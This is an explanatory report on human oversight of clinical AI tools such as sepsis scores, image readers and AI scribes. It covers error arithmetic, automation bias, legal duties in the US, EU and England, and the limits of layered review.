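# Human oversight of clinical AI by clinicians, teams, hospitals and regulators, and the evidence on which layers work

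## The four layers of oversight and what each can see

Clinical AI is machine-learning software, including language models, whose output informs the care of individual patients. Human oversight is the work of noticing when that output is wrong and acting before it harms someone. It has four layers: the clinician who sees the output, the team around that clinician, the institution that runs the software (usually a hospital), and the public bodies that license medical devices and accredit hospitals. People at one layer can miss a failure that is obvious at another, mainly because they receive different information, and at different times.

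### Three kinds of clinical AI

Risk scores run inside the electronic health record, the software that holds a hospital's charts, orders and test results. The usual example is a sepsis alert. A model scans each patient's record and alerts the nurse or doctor when the estimated chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, passes a threshold. Image readers analyse scans, photographs and slides. One such program highlights suspect regions on a CT scan of the head and gives a probability of bleeding. Generative tools produce text. An AI scribe drafts the note from the audio of a consultation, sometimes with a suggested diagnosis for the doctor to verify, and a chat assistant drafts replies to patients' messages.

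None of these is unusual. By 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 1,200 AI tools as medical devices, most of them for imaging, according to *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), the report of a meeting convened by the medical journal JAMA. In a national survey of 2,174 US hospitals, 31.5% reported using generative AI within the record in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

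Regulators review the three kinds of AI unevenly. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes radiology AI as medical device software that regulators review, whereas hospitals often build their own emergency-department risk scores without any such review, and the generative AI in primary care is often a general-purpose product that no device regulator has examined. Part of the reason in the United States is the 21st Century Cures Act, which, as Angus and colleagues explain, excludes administrative software and some types of clinical decision support from the definition of a medical device. A fair share of the tools in use therefore have little or no oversight from regulators, the outermost layer.

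These kinds of AI also differ in how easily a person can check their output. A radiologist can compare the highlighted region with the scan, and a doctor can compare the scribe's note with their memory of a conversation that ended minutes ago. A nurse has less to check a risk score against, because it is a single number and the event it predicts often has not happened yet.

### Who acts, with what information, and how soon

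| Layer | Who acts | What they can see | How soon they can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | The doctor, nurse or other professional who receives the output | One patient, one output, and whatever else they know of the case | Seconds to minutes | Accept the output, check it, or override it |
| Clinical team | Senior doctors, colleagues from other disciplines, the next shift | The same case through several pairs of eyes, and a handful of recent ones | Within a shift, or at the next team meeting | Question the decision, ask for a second opinion, change the plan |
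| Institution | Safety officers, governance committees, IT staff, clinical leads | Many cases together: alarm counts, override rates and, if someone collects them, outcomes | Weeks to months | Restrict the tool, adjust it or switch it off; retrain staff; report to the manufacturer |
| Public regulation | Device regulators and accrediting bodies | The manufacturer's evidence before sale; reports from many hospitals afterwards | Years, as a rule | Refuse or limit clearance, demand changes, recall the product |

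Toro-Tobon describes a case involving the first layer, the individual clinician. An endocrinologist examines a thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and, if the tool turns out to be right, facing liability for a delayed diagnosis. The doctor knows this patient better than any committee will and can act at once, but usually lacks a record of how often the tool has been right about similar nodules.

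This arrangement, in which a clinician must review the output before it affects care, is commonly called "clinician in the loop." In Duke Health's *Comment*, Davy van de Sande and two co-authors argue that a clinician's presence is not enough. They say the clinician also needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The endocrinologist above has the authority and a way to intervene, but perhaps little knowledge of the system or time to assess its output.

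Clinicians seldom decide alone. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) describes how oversight works in clinical teams in England and Wales. A junior doctor proposes a treatment, and a consultant, the senior specialist named as responsible for the patient, asks for the reasoning. The next shift hears the case at handover. For some patients, staff from several disciplines meet to decide the plan. These checks depend on people being able to explain their reasoning, but there may be nobody present who can explain an AI output. Juniors are also reluctant to contradict seniors, a pattern called the "authority gradient", so checking tends to be done by seniors on juniors' work. And if software takes over the tasks juniors learn from, future seniors may be worse at spotting its odd results. The paper draws mostly on published literature, so it shows where a team could catch an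 AI error but not how often teams do.

Hospitals, the third layer, oversee the tool rather than the care of individual patients. In a radiology example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), the radiologist corrects one report, while a clinical safety officer watches trends on a dashboard, a governance committee can limit the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead can suspend it. The surgeons' white paper *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* proposes putting one person in charge of this work, a chief health AI officer who would vet new models, monitor their performance continuously and retire the poor ones. Both works describe what hospitals could do, but hospitals can also miss errors for months. In *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025), a computer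 scientist describes a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher remarked that the data made no sense.

Regulators are the furthest from the patient but have the widest reach, since a recall applies to every hospital that bought the product. Before sale, they rely on evidence from the developer, which, as Angus and colleagues point out, need not include effects on patients' health in real use. After sale, they depend on post-market surveillance, the collection and analysis of safety and performance data from devices in use. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, the legal scholar Price (2026) accepts that some governance can be central and some must be local, but thinks much of it still falls to the individual clinician, who is poorly prepared for it. The law assigns each layer different duties, which may not match what people there can see.

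Gaube and colleagues instead classify oversight by activity. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs, systemic oversight watches many outputs in order to retrain or redesign the system, and compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. Roughly, clinicians and teams do real-time oversight, institutions and manufacturers do systemic oversight, and hospital compliance officers do compliance oversight, backed by the regulator. The scheme treats overseers as roles, which helps explain how the layers connect. One radiologist can use the tool, override it for one patient and then report the pattern to the safety officer. The report is easy to skip, and without it the override helps only that patient, because staff elsewhere in the hospital don't find out about the problem. Having several overseers also risks diffusion of responsibility, where each party watches less because others are watching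 too.

### What 1,000 patients reveal that one alarm does not

Take 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have a disease, and a tool that raises an alarm for those it rates as high risk. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool leaves alone. At 80% sensitivity the tool flags 40 of the 50 and misses 10. At 90% specificity it correctly stays silent for 855 of the other 950 and raises 95 false alarms. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are right, is therefore

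40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%.

Seven in ten alarms can be false even when a tool is 90% specific. The proportion depends heavily on how common the disease is. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes that sensitivity and specificity are generally considered stable for a given test, while predictive values change with prevalence. The German article *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* gives the example of AI that checks electrocardiograms for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. With a sensitivity of 79%, a specificity of 79.5%, and 0.5% of 50-year-olds affected, testing 1,000 patients produces 4 true alarms and 204 false ones, a positive predictive value of 1.9%.

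Doctors do not reliably make this correction in their heads. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems that stated prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, and asked how likely disease was after a positive test. On the prostate cancer problem, 80% of the physicians answered wrongly. Across all eight problems, the physicians' confident wrong answers outweighed their confident right ones, though specialists and senior physicians did better than residents. The sample was small and came from two hospitals, but the results fit decades of earlier findings. A typical mistake is to take the sensitivity for the predictive value, which here would mean believing that an alarm with a 30% chance of being right has an 80% chance.

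If the 1,000 patients are spread over 50 clinicians, each clinician has 20 patients and gets two or three alarms, of which on average fewer than one is right. If the laboratory then changes its equipment and the tool's specificity slips to 80%, false alarms double to 190 and the positive predictive value falls to about 17%. Each clinician now gets four or five alarms, an increase that is hard to distinguish from normal weekly variation. Anyone counting alarms across the whole hospital sees the total rise from 135 to 230.

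Drift is change over time in patients, data or practice that can alter a model's performance, even if the software stays the same. Owens and colleagues list among its causes changes in disease prevalence, new treatment guidelines and a switch of laboratory hardware.

A fall in sensitivity is harder to catch. If it drops from 80% to 60%, the tool misses 20 patients instead of 10, but the number of alarms falls only from 135 to 125, which would not look wrong on a dashboard of alarm counts. To find the 10 additional missed patients, somebody has to learn what happened to the 875 patients the tool did not flag. Only the institution can see the rate, and only if it collects outcomes as well as alarms.

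Most such tools compute a probability, and someone chooses the threshold at which it triggers an alarm. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines two further measures, which describe the probabilities themselves. Discrimination is how well the model ranks people with the disease above people without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. In the example, pairing each of the 50 patients who have the disease with each of the 950 who do not gives 47,500 pairs. An AUROC of 0.90 would mean that the patient with the disease has the higher score in 42,750 of them.

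Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should turn out to have the disease. A model can rank patients well by risk but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing every probability from an ovarian cancer model by 100. The ranking, and so the AUROC, would stay the same, but even a woman at extremely high risk would get a predicted risk too low to justify the more extensive surgery. No clinician could establish miscalibration from one case, since a prediction of 20% is compatible with either outcome.

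Whether a hospital should use the tool depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, so good figures on either measure don't settle the question. For the ovarian model, a common threshold is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer correctly treated. By that standard, 95 false alarms for 40 true ones would be well within the limit. The same ratio might not be acceptable for an alarm that interrupts a nurse forty times a day to little purpose.

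### Automation bias

The arithmetic so far covers only the tool, but what happens to patients also depends on how people use its output. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking for oneself. It can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error). Among the 1,000 patients, the 95 false alarms could lead to commission errors and the 10 missed cases to omission errors.

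In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students in their last two years prescribe for simulated patients, with one dangerous drug hidden in each list. The students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of scenarios without alerts and in 8% with correct alerts. When the software failed to flag the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one instead, they missed the dangerous drug in 78% of scenarios and withheld the safe one in 64%. The researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the system's built-in drug reference. These percentages should not be applied to experienced doctors on a ward, because the participants were students and the faulty version was wrong in every scenario. They do show that the same software can reduce errors when its alerts are correct and increase them when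 they are wrong.

An override rate alone cannot show how well a clinician judges alarms, and a higher rate is not necessarily better. A clinician who rejected all 135 alarms would make no commission errors but would also reject the 40 true ones. A perfect clinician would override only the 95 false alarms, about 70% of the total, but a clinician who dismissed alarms indiscriminately could have the same rate.

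### What it means for a layer to work

The claim that a layer of oversight works can mean that people at that layer detect errors, that they correct them in time, or that patients do better as a result. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Suppose clinicians recognise 70 of the 95 false alarms. An experimenter who knows the right answers can measure this detection in a laboratory, but finding out whether the clinicians then stop the treatment before the first dose requires records from live care. The gap between detecting a problem and acting on it is longer at higher layers. For example, a safety officer may notice drift in March, but the committee with the power to switch the tool off may not meet until June.

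Catching an AI's errors does not guarantee better outcomes, because overseers make errors of their own. A clinician who catches 70 false alarms but dismisses 15 of the 40 true ones may leave patients worse off than one who obeys every alarm. To find out whether a layer of oversight helps, researchers have to compare patients whose care included it with similar patients whose care did not, ideally by assigning patients at random. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by its effect on patients, as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. Most existing standards for responsible AI in health care are less demanding. Angus and colleagues found that they mainly call for hospitals to monitor safety or document that they followed a process, so a hospital can meet them without knowing whether its patients are better off.

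## What laws and official guidance require of each layer

Two tools can look alike to their users but have very different legal standing. Suppose a hospital licenses an image reader that marks possible bleeding on head CT scans, and its own data team builds a sepsis score from its patients' records. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, the company that makes the image reader must satisfy a regulator's rules before selling it. Who must check the sepsis score depends heavily on the country, and for some tasks no one is required to.

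Legal texts show who has a duty, but not whether anyone carries it out. A hospital can require clinicians to review every output while its clinicians click through without reading. Statutes and regulations are legally binding, whereas an agency's guidance explains how the agency interprets the law. Advice from an accrediting body carries less weight still, unless the body makes it a condition of accreditation.

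### United States: which tools need authorisation

A company that wants to sell diagnostic software in the United States usually needs authorisation from the FDA. The most common route is 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through De Novo, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) report in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* that the FDA had authorised over 1,451 AI devices by the end of 2025.

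The exemption for some decision support rests on section 3060(a) of the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. To fall outside the definition of a device, software must meet all four of the Act's criteria, as the law firm Frier Levitt explains. In simplified form, they are:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic device.
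2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Under the first criterion, the image reader remains a device however well it explains its output, because it analyses a medical image. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out this exclusion.

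The fourth criterion matters most for human oversight. In effect, Congress removed regulatory oversight of some software on condition that clinicians could oversee it themselves. But the criterion, as quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), depends on the software's intended purpose, so a company can meet it by displaying the inputs, the logic and the supporting evidence. The company does not have to show that doctors read this material, or that those who read it catch more errors.

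On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria. According to Covington, critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute. It had, for example, favoured software that offered a list of options over software that gave one answer. Under a policy of enforcement discretion, the FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against functions that provide a single output where only one is clinically appropriate, if they meet the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency made these changes without seeking public comment, and that the new guidance never specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

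According to the DocNotes blog post *Clinical Decision Support* (2026), drug interaction checks, lists of possible diagnoses and calculators of long-term risk can qualify for the exemption, but software that detects sepsis, stroke or another acute condition from real-time data cannot. This distinction fits the fourth criterion, because a nurse with minutes to act has little time to review the basis for a recommendation.

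On that reading, the hospital's sepsis score is also a device, yet hospitals often build such scores without any regulator's review, as Toro-Tobon describes. FDA regulations excuse licensed practitioners, such as doctors and dentists, from registering devices they make solely for their own practice, but it is unclear how far this exception extends to a hospital with thousands of staff. If the same data team built a score for ten-year heart risk and showed how it worked, the hospital would have a much better claim to the decision-support exemption.

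### United States: duties once a tool is in use

A manufacturer can seek permission in advance for some software changes by filing a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the company will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the company can make those changes without a new application. The maker of the image reader could, for example, get permission to retrain it on scans from new scanner models, provided its accuracy on a fixed test set does not fall. Conteh and colleagues see these plans as a shift towards continuous assessment of performance. That seems right for changes the company makes on purpose, but a plan does not in itself require anyone in the hospital to look for drift.

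Federal regulations give manufacturers and hospitals different duties to report device problems. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. A hospital has ten working days to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. Hospital reports of malfunctions are voluntary, as are all reports by individual clinicians.

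The reporting rules are better suited to a pump that stops than to a classifier that errs at a known rate. If an AI image reader misses a bleed that the radiologist sees on the same scan, the patient is not harmed and the hospital does not have to report the miss. The manufacturer may not have to report it either. If the company specified a sensitivity of 90%, the reader is expected to miss one bleed in ten, so a single miss is hard to call a malfunction. Only a count of misses would show that the rate had risen to two in ten, and the reporting rules do not require hospitals to keep one.

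Until late 2026, hospitals could at least expect some information about the tools inside their record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies that software, and hospitals need a certified product to take part in a Medicare incentive programme. Under a rule that ONC finalised in the winter of 2023 to 2024, vendors had to manage the risks of the predictive tools that came with the record software and supply "source attributes", meaning facts about how the developer had trained and tested each tool. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that ONC called the source attribute requirements AI model card requirements.

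In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop the model cards, as part of a plan to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven. It received more than 6,400 comments. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. It removed only 14 criteria but still dropped the model cards. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the revised decision-support criterion drops every source attribute, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, and some provisions follow on 1 January 2027.

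Developers may still have to give hospitals information under their contracts, FDA requirements or nondiscrimination law, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). A large hospital can insist on a model card in negotiations, but a small one may have to accept what the vendor offers. The change doesn't affect the home-built sepsis score, because the duty to supply attributes covered tools that came from the vendor.

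Accreditation could fill some of these gaps. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems, technology companies and others. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up a governance structure, protect and inform patients, secure their data, monitor the quality of tools, report safety events confidentially, assess risk and bias, and train staff. It encourages hospitals to ask vendors how they tested their products, to validate those products locally where they can, and to monitor most closely the tools that most directly affect care. All of this could apply to both the sepsis score and the image reader. But the guidance is voluntary, so departing from it by monitoring neither tool would not in itself breach an accreditation standard.

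Several states rely on the individual clinician instead. In Texas, a law in force since September 2025 lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell the patient they are using it. Illinois bars therapists from using AI to make therapeutic decisions, and from using its recommendations unless a licensed professional reviews and approves them. California requires a disclaimer on clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them. Another California law allows only a licensed physician or other competent professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, but it applies to health insurers rather than the doctors and nurses who treat patients.

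None of these state laws sets a minimum review time or requires anyone to check how many errors reviewers catch. In California, a drafted message needs no disclaimer once a reviewer has read it, even if the reviewer spent four seconds on it and didn't compare it with the chart. Whether requiring review protects patients depends on which errors clinicians can detect, and that has to be tested in experiments.

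Conteh and colleagues reviewed 22 studies alongside the federal rules and concluded that no single US body has authority over a tool from its design to its retirement. The FDA oversees the device, ONC the record software, and Medicare's administrators the hospital. Medicare's conditions of participation require each hospital to run a programme to assess and improve quality. A hospital could include its AI tools in that programme, but the requirement is general, so the hospital has wide discretion over what to measure.

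### European Union: two laws for one device

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation covers the image reader, and the high-risk rules of the AI Act will also apply to it. Under the device regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis is in class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, or a higher class if its errors could cause serious harm. The company can sell software in these classes only with a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities designate to assess products. After the sale, the company must actively collect data on how the device performs and report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days and sooner after a death. National law largely determines hospitals' reporting duties.

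The AI Act adds duties about human oversight in particular. It treats an AI device as high-risk if device law requires a third party to assess it, which the image reader's class does. Article 14 is then addressed to the manufacturer, who must build the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Article mentions by name;
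- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar.

For AI that reads images, the last two are easy because the radiologist can ignore the highlighted region. Awareness of automation bias is harder to build into a product. An on-screen warning might satisfy an assessor, but the students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment received such a warning and still followed wrong alerts.

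Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The hospital must follow the manufacturer's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). It must monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the manufacturer and the authorities and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must inform the manufacturer immediately, and then the authorities.

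Of the rules described here, Article 26 comes closest to a legal definition of a competent overseer. It covers most of what van de Sande and his co-authors wanted for the clinician in the loop. It does not mention time, though "support" arguably includes it. Article 26 also gives hospitals a legal duty to suspend a tool, which American law does not.

Fines for breaching the Act's high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Dennstädt and colleagues cite a European study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. Their guide lists an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights among hospitals' duties, but Article 27 requires one only for uses listed in Annex III, so an ordinary diagnostic device does not need one.

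### The 2026 Omnibus and the date for medical devices

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Dennstädt and colleagues give August 2026 as the deadline, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has postponed it. This amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It contains two new dates, which are easy to confuse:

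- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III.
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product under Annex I, which includes medical devices.

The image reader is in the second group, so Articles 14 and 26 will apply to it from August 2028, a year later than the original timetable for regulated products. Annex III lists emergency patient triage, so the earlier date applies to tools for that use. A hospital that built one would have the duties of a provider as well as those of a deployer.

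The Omnibus changed the date for medical devices but otherwise left their basic treatment as it was. The dispute in the negotiations was over the two sections of Annex I. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but reach products in Section B only through the law for their own sector. Machinery moved from Section A to Section B, while medical devices stayed in Section A. MedTech Europe, the industry association, had wanted a single route through device law and expressed its disappointment in *AI Act deal lands* (2026). In practice the manufacturer should still face one combined assessment, as Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, explains in *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*.

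Three smaller changes may matter more to hospitals. The European Commission can now limit how Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 apply to products whose own law already gives equal protection, and it must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. The Commission could therefore use this power to relax the manufacturer's duty to design for oversight (Article 14), on the ground that device law covers it, but not the hospital's duty to oversee (Article 26).

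The Omnibus also rewrote the AI literacy duty, which has applied since February 2025. Hospitals must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. From 2028, Article 26 will also require the people who oversee high-risk tools to be competent.

Under the last change, the high-risk rules will apply to tools already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date. A tool counts as already on the market if the company sold the first unit of that type and model before that date. If the company first sells the image reader in July 2028, a private hospital that installs the unchanged product in 2030 would seem to have no duties under Article 26 for it. Systems intended for use by public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, which probably covers many public hospitals.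 Because the rules depend on when a model was first sold, one hospital could have a legal duty to monitor its image reader in 2029 while another hospital with a similar product has none.

The position may change again. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B as part of a separate reform of device law, according to *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026). In *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing expected that reform to become the main forum for settling how the two laws fit together. If legislators adopt the move as proposed, Article 26 would no longer apply directly to hospitals that use AI devices, and hospitals would keep equivalent duties only if the reformed device law imposed them.

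Article 5(5) of the EU Medical Device Regulation lets a hospital make devices for its own use, such as a home-built sepsis score, without review by a notified body. The hospital must meet the general safety requirements, work under a quality management system, and justify why no equivalent product on the market would serve its patients. It must also review its experience with the device and take any necessary corrective action. American hospitals have no clear equivalent of these duties to validate, monitor and correct.

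The AI Act may add little to this. A device counts as high-risk under Annex I only if it requires third-party assessment, which an in-house device does not. Articles 14 and 26 therefore appear not to apply to the score unless it falls under Annex III, as a triage tool would. Oddly, the Act would require the hospital from 2028 to assign competent overseers to a product that a notified body had already examined, but not to one that no outsider had examined.

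### United Kingdom: a named clinician

In Great Britain, where the AI Act does not apply, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices under regulations from 2002. These put much software in class I, the lowest class, where manufacturers themselves declare that their products comply. Devices in higher classes need a certificate from an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

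The MHRA has been reforming these rules in stages, starting with those that apply after sale. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stronger duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents. To help work out new rules for AI, the agency opened the AI Airlock in 2024, a scheme in which companies and regulators test how existing rules work on real AI products. In September 2025 it launched a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new framework, with recommendations planned for 2026. Neither the Airlock nor the Commission itself places any duty on hospitals.

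In England, two National Health Service (NHS) clinical risk standards have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 applies to organisations that make health software, and DCB0160 applies to organisations that deploy it. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be an experienced clinician with current professional registration and training in clinical risk management.

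The hospital first lists the ways the software could harm patients, rates each for severity and likelihood, and records them in a hazard log with the measures that reduce them. For the image reader, one entry might be that radiologists stop searching the parts of a scan that the software leaves unmarked, and the measure against it might be a rule that they read the scan before seeing the software's marks. The hospital then explains in a safety case why the remaining risk is acceptable. After the tool goes live, staff must update the log as incidents and changes occur.

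These standards apply whether or not the software is a medical device, so they cover the hospital's home-built sepsis score. A score that a hospital builds and uses only on its own patients generally falls outside the British device regulations, because nobody places it on the market. But the hospital is then both maker and deployer, so it must meet both standards and make a named clinician responsible for the safety work. England's is the only one of the three systems that requires a named person to be responsible for a home-built score.

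The standards also have weaknesses. They were written for health software in general, and a hazard log lists only harms that somebody has thought of. The log will include "the score misses a patient with sepsis" from the first day, but that entry won't show whether misses have doubled since the laboratory changed its equipment. The safety officer would also have to arrange to count them. The officer's authority is limited too, because the organisation's senior management remains responsible for accepting the risk and resourcing the work.

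### Who must validate, monitor, report and stop

The table lists the specific duties for each tool at the end of 2026 and gives the start date for EU duties that begin later. "Nobody" means that no rule described above clearly assigns the task. General duties of care still apply, and a court might hold a hospital or clinician liable after an injury.

| Duty | United States | European Union | England |
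|---|---|---|---|
| **Licensed image reader** | | | |
| Validate before sale | Company, for the FDA | Company, with a notified body | Company, with an approved body above class I |
| Validate on the hospital's own patients | **Nobody** | **Nobody** | Hospital must assess risk; **nobody** must measure accuracy |
| Monitor in use | Company, largely through complaints; in the hospital, **nobody** | Company; hospital from August 2028 | Company; hospital, through its hazard log |
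| Report harm | Company; hospital for deaths and serious injuries | Company; hospital if national law requires, and under the AI Act from August 2028 | Company, to the MHRA; hospital, through NHS incident systems |
| Stop | Company or FDA; in the hospital, **nobody** | Company or national authority; hospital from August 2028 | Company or MHRA; hospital management, with its safety officer |
| **Hospital-built sepsis score** | | | |
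| Validate before use | Unclear on paper; in practice **nobody** | Hospital | Hospital, in its safety case |
| Monitor in use | **Nobody** | Hospital | Hospital, through its hazard log |
| Report harm | Hospital, if the score counts as a device | **Nobody** under EU device law; national law may differ | Hospital, through NHS incident systems |
| Stop | **Nobody** | Hospital, as corrective action | Hospital management, with its safety officer |

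The American column has the most gaps, mostly inside the hospital. For the image reader, the company answers to the FDA, and in some states the clinician must review what AI produces, but no federal rule clearly makes anyone between them responsible for how well the tool works on that hospital's patients. No company is involved with the sepsis score, so the hospital is the only layer above the bedside that could notice a fault, yet it has the fewest binding duties. Many American hospitals may well validate and monitor their tools anyway, and surveys can show how many do.

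Clinical teams have no row because these rules hardly mention them and instead place duties on companies, hospitals and individual professionals. They don't require anyone to bring an AI output to a team meeting, mention it at handover or ask a colleague for a second opinion on it, although a hospital could add any of these checks to its own procedures.

Even where the table shows a duty to monitor, none of these rules expressly requires a hospital to find out what happened to the patients a tool did not flag. A hospital could keep its logs, update its hazard log and report every known injury, and still not learn of the ten additional missed patients in the earlier example.

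## Why adding a layer may or may not add safety

When nobody is responsible for a check, the obvious remedy is to assign it to someone. A hospital could have a second doctor countersign the first doctor's decision on a sepsis alert, or a legislature could require hospitals to monitor their image-reading AI. These additions help if the new overseers catch errors that the existing ones miss. They help much less if everyone misses the same errors, and they can make care less safe if each overseer relaxes because the others are there.

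### Reason's successive defences

The usual argument for layers comes from the psychologist James Reason, who summarised his "Swiss cheese" model of accidents in *Human error: models and management* (2000). Each safeguard in a hazardous system is like a slice of cheese with holes in it. If an error passes through a hole in one slice, the next slice normally stops it. Harm follows only when holes in all the slices line up.

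If an AI image reader misses a small bleed on a head CT, the radiologist may still see it. If the radiologist misses it too, the emergency doctor may notice that the patient is too drowsy for someone with a clean scan, and the consultant on the next morning's round may order another. Together they have a good chance of catching the bleed even if none of them is very reliable.

Reason divided the causes of holes into active failures, which are the slips and lapses of people in direct contact with the patient, and latent conditions, which managers and designers create long beforehand. A shortage of radiologists, for example, is a latent condition that can lead to hurried readings by day and no second reader at night, so one cause opens holes in two slices. Reason's account therefore allows for safeguards that fail together, although the picture of separate slices makes this easy to forget.

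If safeguards fail independently, their miss rates multiply, so two checks that each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a hundred. Engineers use this arithmetic to build reliable systems from unreliable parts, and it is the main reason to expect a second human check to be worth adding.

### Two reviewers can be worse than one

Take an AI that gives 50 wrong outputs in 1,000 cases. If one reviewer catches a share c₁ of the errors, and another catches a share c₂ of those that remain, the number left is

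50 × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂).

The catch rates below are invented for illustration. Experiments with clinicians supply measured ones.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer who catches 60% | 50 × 0.4 | 20 |
| Two independent reviewers who each catch 60% | 50 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 8 |
| Two reviewers who each catch 90% of the 25 easy errors and 30% of the 25 hard ones | (25 × 0.1 × 0.1) + (25 × 0.7 × 0.7) | 12.5 |
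| Two reviewers who catch the same 30 errors and miss the same 20 | 50 − 30 | 20 |
| Two reviewers who relax, one to 40% and the other to 20% | 50 × 0.6 × 0.8 | 24 |

In the last row, both reviewers check less carefully, the first because a second review will follow and the second because the first reviewer has already signed off. The hospital pays for two reviewers but lets through four more errors than it would with one.

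That result requires both reviewers to relax a lot. If each still caught 50% of errors, together they would miss 12.5, compared with 20 for one reviewer catching 60%. The advantage disappears when each catches only about 37%, because together they then miss about 40% of errors (0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.4), as many as the single reviewer.

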